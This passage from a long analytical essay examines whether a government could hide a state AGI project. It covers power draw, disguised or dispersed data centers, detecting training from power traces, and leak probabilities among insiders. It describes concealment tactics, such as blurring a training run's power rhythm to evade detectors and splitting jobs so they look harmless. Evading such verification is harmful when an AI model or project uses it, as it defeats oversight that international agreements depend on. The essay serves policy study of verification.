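This estimate assumes a treaty, which is the larger problem with using it as a guide to the present. Without a treaty, neither China nor the United States has inspectors in the other's data centers, and Nvidia doesn't give Beijing its customer list. Nobody has to declare a site, so an undeclared one breaks no rule and gives no grounds for an inspection. A determined state could therefore probably hide more today than the estimate suggests. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the treaty is achievable. In his view, a shared danger does not settle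 who keeps the technological lead or who inspects military sites, and Washington is most likely to reject the very concessions that would attract China.

### How much power would a hidden project need?

A hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 600 megawatts of IT power, based on Epoch's entry for Omaha. In 2026 that site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, or 1.19 kilowatts each. Epoch projects that in the second half of 2028 it will have 904,000 on 395 megawatts, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At that rate the hidden project would need about 220 megawatts.

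Even the lower figure is an average that includes older chips in older buildings. The fifth building should add 401,000 H100-equivalents on 79 megawatts, so a project that could buy only chips of that generation would need about 100 megawatts for 500,000 H100-equivalents. A project that had to rely on Huawei's present chips would need far more. If each of the four AI buildings at Horinger has a quarter of the 286 megawatts, the three in operation use about 2.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and 500,000 would need around 1,300 megawatts. This estimate is very rough because of the uncertainty about Horinger's chips, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 760 to 3,000 megawatts.

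These figures leave out cooling and other overheads, which add 20 to 50 percent according to Epoch AI. Oak Ridge's average of 269 megawatts in August 1945 covered the whole site, so the fourth column is the fair comparison.

| Hardware | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | IT power for 500,000 (MW) | Whole site (MW) | Multiple of Oak Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, 2026 | 2.6 | 1,320 | 1,590–1,990 | 6–7 |
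| Google Omaha, 2026 | 1.19 | 600 | 710–890 | 2.7–3.3 |
| Google Omaha, projected 2028 | 0.44 | 220 | 260–330 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Newest Omaha building, 2028 | 0.20 | 100 | 120–150 | 0.4–0.6 |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and that of half a million at about 650 megawatts, which is close to the 2026 figure for Omaha.

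With good chips, a hidden project in 2028 would need about as much electricity as Oak Ridge did, or less. That demand was unusually large in Oak Ridge's time but would not be in 2028. The largest known AI site by power, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment alone, and the fifth largest has 473. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the Federation's study cites, estimates that data centers use 4 to 5 percent of American electricity and expects them to use 9 to 17 percent by 2030. An analyst who looked only at power would see one more data center among dozens. This would help a government hide the site's purpose much more than its existence.

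Better chips are making a project's existence easier to hide. The power needed for the same compute falls by nearly two-thirds between the 2026 and 2028 figures for Omaha, and the cooling equipment shrinks with it. But developers keep using more compute, and a state that wants to lead would have to keep up with them.

### Underground, disguised or dispersed

A government might also try to make its sites harder to recognize by building underground, disguising a data center as another kind of plant, or dividing the work among several places.

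Building underground hides a data center's roof but not the digging, power supply or heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that methods for finding underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other facilities, so a discovery would only be a reason to investigate further. It proposes combining these methods with analysis of power grids and off-grid generators, signals intelligence, and human sources such as spies, whistleblowers and interviews. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow is a precedent, since Western agencies discovered it even though it was inside a mountain.

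Some people have suggested that a state could put data centers under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy these would be to detect, and considers detection by heat, sound and visual surveillance. It is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale frontier training requires.

Disguising the project as another industry is harder to rule out. Oak Ridge was one of many large war plants in 1943, and a modern country has many large buildings that use a lot of power. But a real factory takes in materials and sends out products, and someone watching the gates might notice that a disguised data center did neither. Thermal images could also help. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched a satellite that can measure heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters, which the Federation of American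 Scientists expects to be sharp enough to show useful details of a data center. However, the Federation says there is not yet a reliable way to search automatically for data centers among other industrial buildings.

The most serious of these objections is that a project could be spread across several sites. In the simplest form of distributed training, each site trains on its own share of the data, and the sites regularly combine their changes to the model. Connections between cities are much slower than those inside a building, so engineers have to reduce how much data the sites exchange. As they get better at this, several data centers can work as one, and no single site has to be large enough to stand out.

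According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Smaller sites are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings, there are more buildings to check, and fewer people work at each site. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at about 500 worldwide, and the number below that size must be far greater. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of any AI agreement to break down as the compute needed for a violation falls.

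They also reviewed eight proposals for international agreements. Six include satellite surveillance, five include monitoring of power consumption, and five include whistleblower protection. Two have no method for finding hidden sites.

The best way to find a project split over twenty towns is to track chips instead of buildings. Splitting the project doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, so a complete record of who received chips would show the same number unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking every new chip from the factory is feasible now because so few companies are involved. Tracking would miss chips bought before it began, and it needs the cooperation of the governments where the factories are. A government running its own secret project would be unlikely to cooperate.

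Dispersal also creates more chances for someone to talk, because each extra site needs its own staff, contractors, power connection and cover story. Hiding a project limits its size. The hidden project in the AI 2040 scenario has less than 2 percent of the compute that Berg and Ho thought an American national project could assemble a year earlier. A government that wanted AGI before its rivals would have to either accept this handicap or build at full size and let everyone see the sites.

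## Can the purpose of a visible data center be hidden?

A government that built at full size would have to hide the purpose of a huge plant in plain sight, as Groves did in 1943. Its equipment would make that purpose easier to hide. The machines at Y-12 could do little except separate atoms by weight, so a physicist who got a good look at one could have worked out what it was for. The chips in a data center can train a model, answer customers' questions or run scientific simulations, and the building looks much the same in every case.

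### Large sites with unknown users

Big data centers are now ordinary. The 99 AI sites in Epoch AI's *Data centers* can draw an average of about 206 megawatts each. Sites typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, so the average one draws roughly half of what Oak Ridge did in August 1945. The research firm Trivium China (2026) reported in May that Inner Mongolia had about 17 percent of China's AI compute and planned to expand it more than tenfold. Where such sites are legal and common, a state can leave the building in plain sight and only has to make it pass for one of the others.

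A site can also change its use. Meta's Prometheus began in 2017 as a conventional data center and switched to frontier AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Outsiders could follow the change because the site's power rose from 319 megawatts toward a projected 1,360 or more by late 2026. A change of tenant is much harder to see because a lease doesn't change what is visible on the roof. According to Trivium, xAI has leased its entire Colossus 1 campus in Memphis to Anthropic, which people know because the news reported it.

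Many rental deals stay secret. Epoch AI concedes that even a perfect analysis of a site sometimes doesn't show who uses it or how much of it they use. Not knowing the user can also make the estimate of compute wrong, since it usually depends on knowing whose chips are inside. If a government put its own chips in a cloud company's building, an analyst might get both the user and the hardware wrong.

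A state AGI project also differs from a commercial one in its contracts and in who has authority over it, not physically. Officials could take over a company's existing training program without moving any chips.

### An idea everyone has heard of

The main difference from 1943 is public awareness, which makes secrecy harder. Very few Americans suspected their government of building an atomic bomb, but AGI is a publicly stated aim. The American commission publicly called for a Manhattan Project-like program, and two months later *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) discussed the military consequences in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* calls AGI a top-priority project in the Communist Party's technology planning. Since 2020, Beijing has had a state-backed institute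 with "General Artificial Intelligence" in its name.

A government cannot restore the public ignorance that helped hide the Manhattan Project's purpose. A neighbor who sees a very large data center with no company's name on it can guess what it might be for without specialist knowledge.

But guessing what such sites are for in general reveals little about any one of them. Suppose that one of the 99 sites on Epoch's list were secretly a state AGI project and an analyst had no idea which, so that each site had about a 1 percent chance of being the one. Finding a clue at one site that was ten times as likely at a secret project as at a commercial site would raise that site's chance to only about 9 percent. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise it to about 50 percent. The cover story can therefore work even if people think of AGI, as long as it keeps the clues few and weak.

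### What a cover story would have to explain

The type of chip would rule out some cover stories. As far as Epoch knows, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, which are too coarse for many simulations of physical systems. A government that claimed to be forecasting the weather would have trouble explaining an order for several hundred thousand chips that work best with 8-bit numbers. "AI for science" would be more plausible, especially in a country with a real program of that kind, such as the American Genesis Mission. The government would mainly have to convince suppliers and staff, since few others would see the chips.

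The network is also a clue to the building's purpose for the same people. A finished model can run on a small group of chips, so a network that connects chips across the whole building suggests training. It doesn't suggest that a government is running the project, since commercial developers build the same kind of network.

Security is easier to explain, because commercial data centers have fences and guards too. Soldiers at the gate would be harder to explain.

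A data center with no apparent customers is not always suspicious. Joseph Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, writes that many of China's AI data centers reportedly stand unused. In the United States, large sites with one unnamed user are familiar. A very large project would be harder to hide. The national project that Berg and Ho described would take most of the country's AI hardware, and the companies that had been renting it would notice when they could no longer get any.

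### Telling training from other work

It is hard to tell a data center's purpose from ordinary electricity records. A data center draws a great deal of power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and factories that run continuously, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts, so a claim that a data center was mining bitcoin would be plausible to someone who had only its power bills.

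A faster meter can help reveal whether a data center is training a model. During training, the chips switch between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Serving customers usually produces no such rhythm, because requests start and finish at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows the rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it identified at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. An operator can try to blur the rhythm, but the detector still caught 87 percent of runs within a day against the most effective disguise tested. In small-scale training, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed.

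These results come from a model of a data center's power use, since measurements from whole facilities are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues also stress that the detector finds a repeating pattern, which does not always come from training. Running a trained AI model on a large batch of stored questions could produce a similar pattern.

A company training its next chatbot and a government training AGI would produce the same rhythm, so the rhythm can't reveal a site's purpose. A site with no clear rhythm could also be part of an AGI project, because when a model practices tasks in the later rounds of training, the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers.

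A rival government would also need to meter the site's power supply, which it could hardly do without an agreement or a spy. The landlord and the utility can observe the swings in power use more easily. These are large enough that data center and grid operators already treat them as an engineering problem, so both would probably learn that a large model was being trained there.

A cloud company can also recognize training by its size, since few other jobs use thousands of chips for many days. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this method as unlikely to work between countries. A state that is effectively a site's only customer can split a large job into smaller ones that look harmless.

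### The complex outside Beijing

In January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese military was building a complex of about 1,500 acres, about 30 kilometers southwest of Beijing. American intelligence believed it would be a wartime command center at least ten times the size of the Pentagon, and some analysts called it Beijing Military City. AsiaNews' *A military command centre 10 times larger than the Pentagon* (2025), which summarizes the story, says guards turned visitors away and signs banned drones and photographs. The site had no showrooms, which Chinese property developments normally have. According to El Cronista's *China está construyendo un complejo militar diez veces más grande*, a Spanish version of the report, the Chinese embassy in Washington said it did not know the details.

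People who studied the images disagreed about how much they showed. Newsmax's *US Intel* (2025) quotes Renny Babiarz, a former imagery analyst for the US government, as saying that they suggested "several possible underground facilities linked via possible underground passageways". A China researcher was more confident, saying that the fortress "only serves one purpose", as a doomsday bunker for the military, according to extracts in a forum thread called *Beijing Military City*. Other experts doubted that the ground was suitable for bunkers.

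In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests that the complex may have another purpose, hiding an AGI program. Webster argues that the site has plenty of room for a huge data center, that a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat, and that a command center would justify the heavy security. The commentary grants that a "preliminary, non-specialist review" found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, but adds that China would try to conceal any evidence of a covert AGI program.

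That last point means the suspicion can survive any search that comes up empty. If China could hide every trace, an analyst would find nothing whether or not the project existed, so finding nothing wouldn't be evidence either way. But that assumption is too strong, since even an underground data center needs cooling and power. A careful search that found no sign of either should be some evidence against an AGI site.

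Webster also writes that the complex's "stated purpose" provides plausible deniability, but China does not seem to have stated one. AsiaNews notes that there was no official mention of the site on the Chinese internet, and it was American officials who interpreted the site as a command center.

The suspicion also appeared without its caveat in an August 2025 War on the Rocks article by Webster, to which the commentary links. The article lists preparations the United States could make for an AGI race, including laying the groundwork for a gigantic state AGI campus, "something China may be considering" for Beijing Military City. It thus uses a guess about a construction site as a minor argument for an American project, but gives no evidence for the guess. Elsewhere, it says there is little public evidence that the Chinese state sees an AGI breakthrough as a threat calling for extreme measures.

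### A tenant in a commercial campus

Suppose a cloud company builds a 300-megawatt campus with nothing military about it outside an American town, and a government agency rents two of the buildings through a contractor. The company's name is on the gate, its usual guards check badges, and the agency's researchers log in from another city.

Ordinary business secrecy would provide much of the concealment that Groves had to organize. *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that nondisclosure agreements hid a tech company's negotiations with state and local officials in Louisiana, to the surprise of residents, and that companies use them around the country. According to *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026), developers want to keep financing terms, engineering designs and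 the identities of potential tenants confidential. An investigator would want this information because it could show who paid for the buildings, whether their network suited training and who used them. The town's officials could sign such an agreement without suspecting that a government agency was involved.

The cover would also be mostly true, like Biopreparat's cover of making vaccines. The other buildings would hold real customers' servers, which a visitor could see. The Avery Review describes northern Virginia's data centers as serving everything from grocery shopping to military operations, so even a reporter who found the agency's name on the lease might learn only that the government rents computers.

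Nondisclosure agreements are risky because they cause resentment. Shannon McManus, a former sheriff's deputy who lives near the Louisiana site, is one of several residents who have objected to the secrecy. People who are angry about a data center have a reason to find out who is behind it, and the Army's trouble with the newspapers near Hanford began in a similar way.

Size is a more serious limit on secrecy. Berg and Ho's national project would fill about 25 campuses like this one, even if the agency rented every building. Each campus would have a landlord and a utility that knew something about the project. A government could hide a modest project among commercial tenants, but one that took most of the country's compute would be too large to pass as an ordinary tenant.

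### Proof and suspicion

The commercial cover would probably fool neighbors, local officials, construction crews and most of the press, at least until an insider talked. It might also fool most of the legislature, since a payment for computing services sounds as routine as "expediting production". The landlord and the chip supplier would know roughly how much compute the tenant had, though not necessarily what it was training.

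A rival state is harder to mislead usefully, because it can act without being sure. How sure it has to be depends on what it plans to do. Joining a race takes very little evidence, as the mistaken American fear of a German bomb showed. Attacking takes more, because the attacker has to know where to aim, a point that was part of Johnson's case against bombing China's nuclear sites. Convincing other governments probably takes the strongest evidence, such as the photographs from inside the Syrian reactor.

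AGI might lower the standard of proof for an attack. The blogger Zvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that a country facing a rival's superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would know that waiting could be fatal, and might consider preventive action up to outright war. Webster thinks that if AGI is close and would make its first owner the permanent superpower, Washington should expect Beijing to act aggressively, even violently. These are guesses about a choice no government has yet faced, but they make it doubtful that a rival would wait for proof of what a data center is for.

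A state that hid its project among a hundred similar sites would therefore get more protection against a strike than against a race. A rival that believed in a hidden project but couldn't find it might treat every large data center in the country as a possible target, and a government with no such project would find it very hard to prove that it had none.

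## Can progress be hidden, and would the people who know stay silent?

A rival government that correctly picked out the one state AGI project among a hundred ordinary data centers would still not know how close the project was to AGI. American analysts had a similar problem in 1965, when they knew how much electricity the Soviet uranium plants used but not how much enriched uranium they produced. The problem is worse with AI because developers keep changing their methods, and a better method doesn't alter the building.

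### Why compute is a poor guide to progress

A model's ability depends on the compute, data, and algorithms used to train it. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that chips and data centers are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Scher also cites a study of the innovations behind the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less than eight H100-equivalents of compute, which would fit in a single server and be too small for a satellite to find.

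Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the gains due to better data from those due to better models. They took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared them on fairly easy tests. Six years of better data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and six years of better recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, together they equal about a 44-fold increase, which an observer who only counted chips would have missed. The experiment covered small models and public methods, so the figure for a secretive developer could be quite different.

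Compute still limits what a project can do. Scher notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers trying to advance the frontier need a lot of chips to test them. An estimate of a project's compute is therefore better evidence of how much progress was possible than of how much the project has made.

OpenAI's record shows how much outsiders can miss. In November 2026 its chief scientist published the company's pretraining loss going back to 2022 (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted a line to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156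 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of its own code, so the exact ratio may not mean much, but the change is large.

Outside researchers had lacked such figures. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the release as long-awaited information from a closed lab that pretraining was still improving. A forum user, gw (2026), argued in response to METR's analysis, in *gw's Shortform*, that the jump fits what people already knew: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research paying off at once. This is a good objection, because an attentive outsider might have guessed that a jump was coming. But gw matched the public clues to the chart after seeing it, which is much easier than predicting the size of the jump.

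Even the loss figures would have misled a spy who stole nothing else. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from later rounds of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Someone with only those numbers in late 2025 might have thought OpenAI was making no progress.

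### What developers held back in 2026

OpenAI did not have to publish these figures, and Pachocki writes that the decision "took some consideration" because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. In December Anthropic's chief science officer released a similar curve and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's chart also included an internal model that was ahead of everything the company had released, and outsiders knew that model's figure only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

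Internal models have also produced results that outsiders did not expect. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions on which computer scientists had built many other results. One concerned the time a computer needs to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the other the time it needs to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The speedups are tiny in practice, but many experts had believed that no speedup of this kind was possible. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof. Alman and Vassilevska Williams received it privately, then simplified and strengthened it, and most of their field learned of it when their paper appeared.

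The proof is clear evidence that a developer can hold an important result without outsiders knowing. It is weaker evidence that the internal model was far ahead of public ones. Vassilevska Williams thinks Claude models already on sale could have found the proof if given two simple prompts and a student's unpublished notes on the same approach.

Anthropic did something similar in July. It published two attacks found by Claude Mythos, a model it had not yet released, according to *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026). One attack was on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, and the other was on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher.

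The public learned of these results because a company announced them, and companies have customers and investors to impress. A state project would have less reason to announce anything. In the closest case so far, developers took findings about encryption to the government instead of announcing them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. These conversations had been going on since the summer, and the public heard nothing about them for months.

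### Signals that would remain

A government that stopped its developers from announcing results might still give itself away if the developers stopped publishing papers, their researchers disappeared from public work, or their products stalled.

The Soviet physicist Flerov correctly inferred secret work on a bomb from a sudden lack of papers on fission, but he could do so only because physicists had been publishing freely until then. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the leading AI developers had already stopped publishing their advances. Secrecy ordered by a government would therefore be hard to distinguish from the secrecy that competition had already produced.

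Papers can also keep appearing while the important results stay hidden. One source in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, said that Anthropic had been holding back on cryptography research since October 2026. Yet Anthropic published four cryptography papers on November 30, which may have described work from before the pause. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that the government was alarmed by other findings, which remained unpublished. Someone watching for a gap in the papers would have noticed nothing unusual.

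Missing researchers would be a better clue in some circumstances. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development, few enough for an intelligence agency to follow many of them. If a hundred well-known researchers left their companies within a few months and stopped appearing at conferences, a rival would notice. But a government that took over an existing company's program could leave the researchers in their usual offices, and many of them had not been publishing anyway.

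Stalled products are the most ambiguous sign. A developer might delay a model because a training run failed, chips were short or safety tests went badly. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. Outsiders apparently had not inferred this from release dates. A state project could also let its companies keep selling slightly older models if it could spare the chips to run them.

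A government's own effort to protect people is another signal it would find hard to suppress. In early December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, and several technology firms announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than people had thought. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and Google and Mozilla sped up their move to newer encryption. They did not explain how to break anything, but anyone could infer that somebody had made progress. The government could have said nothing, but then a rival might have found the same weaknesses while American banks still relied on the old protocols. Progress that creates no such danger would be easier to keep quiet.

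A rival would know from these signals that something had changed, but hardly any of them would show how close the project was to AGI. To learn that, the rival would need someone inside the project.

### Could AI researchers work like the operators at Y-12?

Most workers at Oak Ridge could not reveal the project's aim because they did not know it. Some jobs in an AI project would be just as narrow. An electrician or a technician who replaces faulty chips does not need to know what the model can do, and neither does a chemist who writes practice questions for it. It is less clear whether researchers could do their jobs without knowing.

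Aschenbrenner thinks that probably only dozens of people at any one developer need the key details of a given breakthrough, although more need the general idea. By his account, thousands of people across the leading developers had access to the most important secrets in 2024, with basically no vetting and no separation between teams. If he is right, a government could greatly reduce the number of people who know how a new method works.

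Access to the model itself can be restricted too. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that most work at a lab does not require direct access to the weights, the numbers set during training (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025). The strictest precautions would therefore apply only to small groups working directly on frontier models.

These measures protect the training methods and the model weights, but hiding progress is harder. Operators at Y-12 enriched uranium without ever using the bomb it was for. AI developers, however, want their staff to use internal models every day to write code and help with research, and anyone who uses a model for a week will have a fair idea of how good it is. A government could restrict its best model to fifty people, but everyone else on the project would then have to work without it, which would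 slow the project more the closer the model came to AGI.

Nobody has measured how much compartments would slow AI research. Aschenbrenner uses a 10 percent slowdown as an illustration, and argues that a country is better off keeping 90 percent of its speed than letting rivals steal everything. That is sensible if the slowdown is anywhere near 10 percent. But Szilard blamed compartments for an eighteen-month delay in the bomb project, and a delay that long would be ruinous in an AI race. AI methods that work in small experiments also often fail in large ones, so a team running small experiments needs to know what happened in the large runs. Strict compartments would keep those results from the team.

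Vetting would also take time. AI Frontiers notes that a standard government background check can take months or years, and that by some measures nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. Turning them all away would deprive the project of a lot of talent, but hiring them would require investigating far more foreign ties than Groves did. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, doubted that top engineers would accept isolation. He said they would join a startup instead if they were told to live in rural North Dakota.

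Aschenbrenner's best evidence that private firms can keep such secrets is the record of quantitative trading firms. People have told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep it. The comparison works for methods but less well for the existence of a dangerous model. A trader has little reason to think the public needs to hear about a trading strategy, while an AI researcher may well think the public needs to hear about AGI.

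Automation could let an AGI project rely on fewer informed people than Groves needed. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research within several years, and perhaps all of it. A project that automated most of its research might need only a few hundred people who understood what it had achieved.

### The chance that somebody talks

How much does it help to have fewer people who know? Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a paper in the journal *PLoS ONE*, offers a formula for the chance that a secret comes out from inside:

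L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

- L is the chance that at least one leak has exposed the secret by time t.
- t is the time in years.
- N is the number of people who know the secret.
- p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident.
- φ is the expected number of exposures a year, which Grimes sets equal to the chance that at least one of the N people exposes the secret in a year.
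- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The Manhattan Project had about 125,000 workers at its peak. If all of them had known the secret for three years, the chance of exposure would have been about 70 percent, using Grimes's lowest value for p, 4.09 in a million. At that value, (1 − p)^N is about 0.600, so φ is 0.400, tφ is 1.20 and e^(−1.20) is about 0.30. If 2,000 people had known for the same three years, φ would have been about 0.0081, tφ 0.024 and the chance of exposure 2.4 percent.

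The first figure greatly overstates the wartime project's risk because only people who know the secret count toward N. If about 1,250 workers knew, as Wellerstein's guess implies, the same formula gives 1.5 percent. Compartments lower the calculated risk by limiting how many people know the secret.

| People who know | Exposed within 3 years, lowest leak rate | Exposed within 3 years, highest leak rate |
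|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 70% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 2.4% | 69% |
| 1,250 | 1.5% | 55% |

The last column uses Grimes's highest value of p, which is 60 times the lowest. A project with 2,000 insiders will almost certainly stay secret for three years at the lowest value, but probably won't at the highest.

Both values come from scandals that eventually came out. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each did, and solved for p:

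- PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance program, lasted about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it. Grimes counts 30,000 people, which gives the lowest rate.
- The Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, lasted 25 years after it became clearly unethical. With 6,700 people, the rate is almost the same, 4.20 in a million.
- The FBI's faulty forensic work lasted six years after the bureau learned of the problem. With 500 people, this gives the highest rate, about 245 in a million.

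The sample leaves out secrets that never came out, so the estimated leak rates could be too high. Grimes acknowledges this but thinks a larger error pushes the estimates the other way. The figure of 30,000 people for PRISM counts the NSA's whole staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. Overcounting the people who knew makes the estimated chance that any one of them would leak too low. Grimes may be right, but three cases are far too few to settle it.

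The formula also underestimates the chance of exposure for large groups. If each person acts independently, the chance that nobody talks in three years is (1 − p)^(3N). For 125,000 people at the lowest rate, this puts the chance of exposure at 78 percent, while the formula gives 70. The formula's figure is lower because φ can never exceed one, however many people know. For 2,000 people at the lowest rate, the two results are almost the same. A correction by Grimes (2016) fixed a different error, which affected groups whose size changes over time, and did not change the results for groups of constant size.

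A larger problem is that the formula assumes leaks are independent. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) restates this assumption and describes the process as "memoryless", meaning that a year of silence doesn't change the chance of a leak in the next. But people influence each other. If one researcher resigns and speaks out, reporters start calling the others. An accident at the project could frighten fifty people on the same day, or a prosecution could silence people who had been about to talk. If leaks come in clusters, then for the same average number of leaks, a secret is more likely to never leak at all than the formula implies, but also more likely to collapse completely once the first person speaks.

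Grimes also assumes that one leak is enough to expose a secret. But in 1944 a Cleveland newspaper named Los Alamos and its director, and the Manhattan Project stayed secret.

### Leaks and resignations in 2026

The encryption findings are a small test of how people in AI behave when the government wants silence. The NSA asked the developers to pause their work on code-breaking and, according to Faisal, to confine any further research to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The Information, a technology news site, reported on November 30 that OpenAI had paused some of this work. On December 3 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had prompted the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. A few days later two people told Reuters that Google had stopped too. VandeHei is less sure that all the companies complied.

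The request became public within about two months of the first known pause, and the progress behind it within about half a year. That is fast by Grimes's standards. If 500 people had known for half a year (an invented number, since nobody has published the real one), even his highest leak rate would give only about a 6 percent chance of exposure. One case is limited evidence, particularly when people know about it only because it leaked. Some officials may also have welcomed the story, since the NSA was about to warn the public anyway. Still, the case suggests that more than 4 people in a million talk each year in this industry.

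Reporters learned which companies had paused, roughly when, and what rules the NSA was considering. They either did not learn the mathematics or did not print it. A state AGI project might similarly keep its methods secret while newspapers reported its approximate progress.

The year's two best-known resignations also revealed opinions rather than methods. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

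Neither was a leak of classified information, and their employers' aims were already public, but the motive is relevant here. Loyalty to the soldiers was a reason to keep quiet at Oak Ridge, whereas some AI researchers believe their own project could kill everyone, so loyalty to the public may be a reason for them to talk. A secret state project would hire from the same group of researchers.

### Would clearances and prison keep people quiet?

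Coxon and Robinson, however, worked for private companies, where they risked at most their careers and perhaps a lawsuit. Aschenbrenner says only a government can impose measures such as intense vetting, constant monitoring, reduced freedom to leave and the threat of imprisonment for leaks. Scher guesses that if governments banned frontier AI research, the threat of punishment and social stigma would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. That estimate is speculative and concerns doing forbidden research rather than talking about permitted research, but fear of prison would probably keep many people quiet.

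The American government may already be moving toward this kind of secrecy. The Jerusalem Post reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and a first look at any significant findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. It is unclear whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. Governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and an American attempt to control advanced encryption in the 1990s failed.

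Grimes's cases give the reply little support. Snowden had a clearance and faced prison, but he still revealed PRISM. The leak rate for PRISM is nearly the same as the rate for Tuskegee, a public health study that involved no such threat. The counts of people are too rough for this to prove that clearances are useless. But the low rate of 4 in a million already describes an agency full of cleared staff, so it would be a mistake to assume that clearances would lower it much further.

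The NSA tightened its controls after Snowden's leaks. Anne Neuberger, who was then its chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to treat trusted insiders as a possible threat. It began to require two people to approve high-risk tasks, watched for unusual behavior and carried out independent audits. These measures make it harder to steal thousands of documents, but they are much less effective at stopping someone from telling a reporter a single sentence from memory, such as "the new model does my job better than I do".

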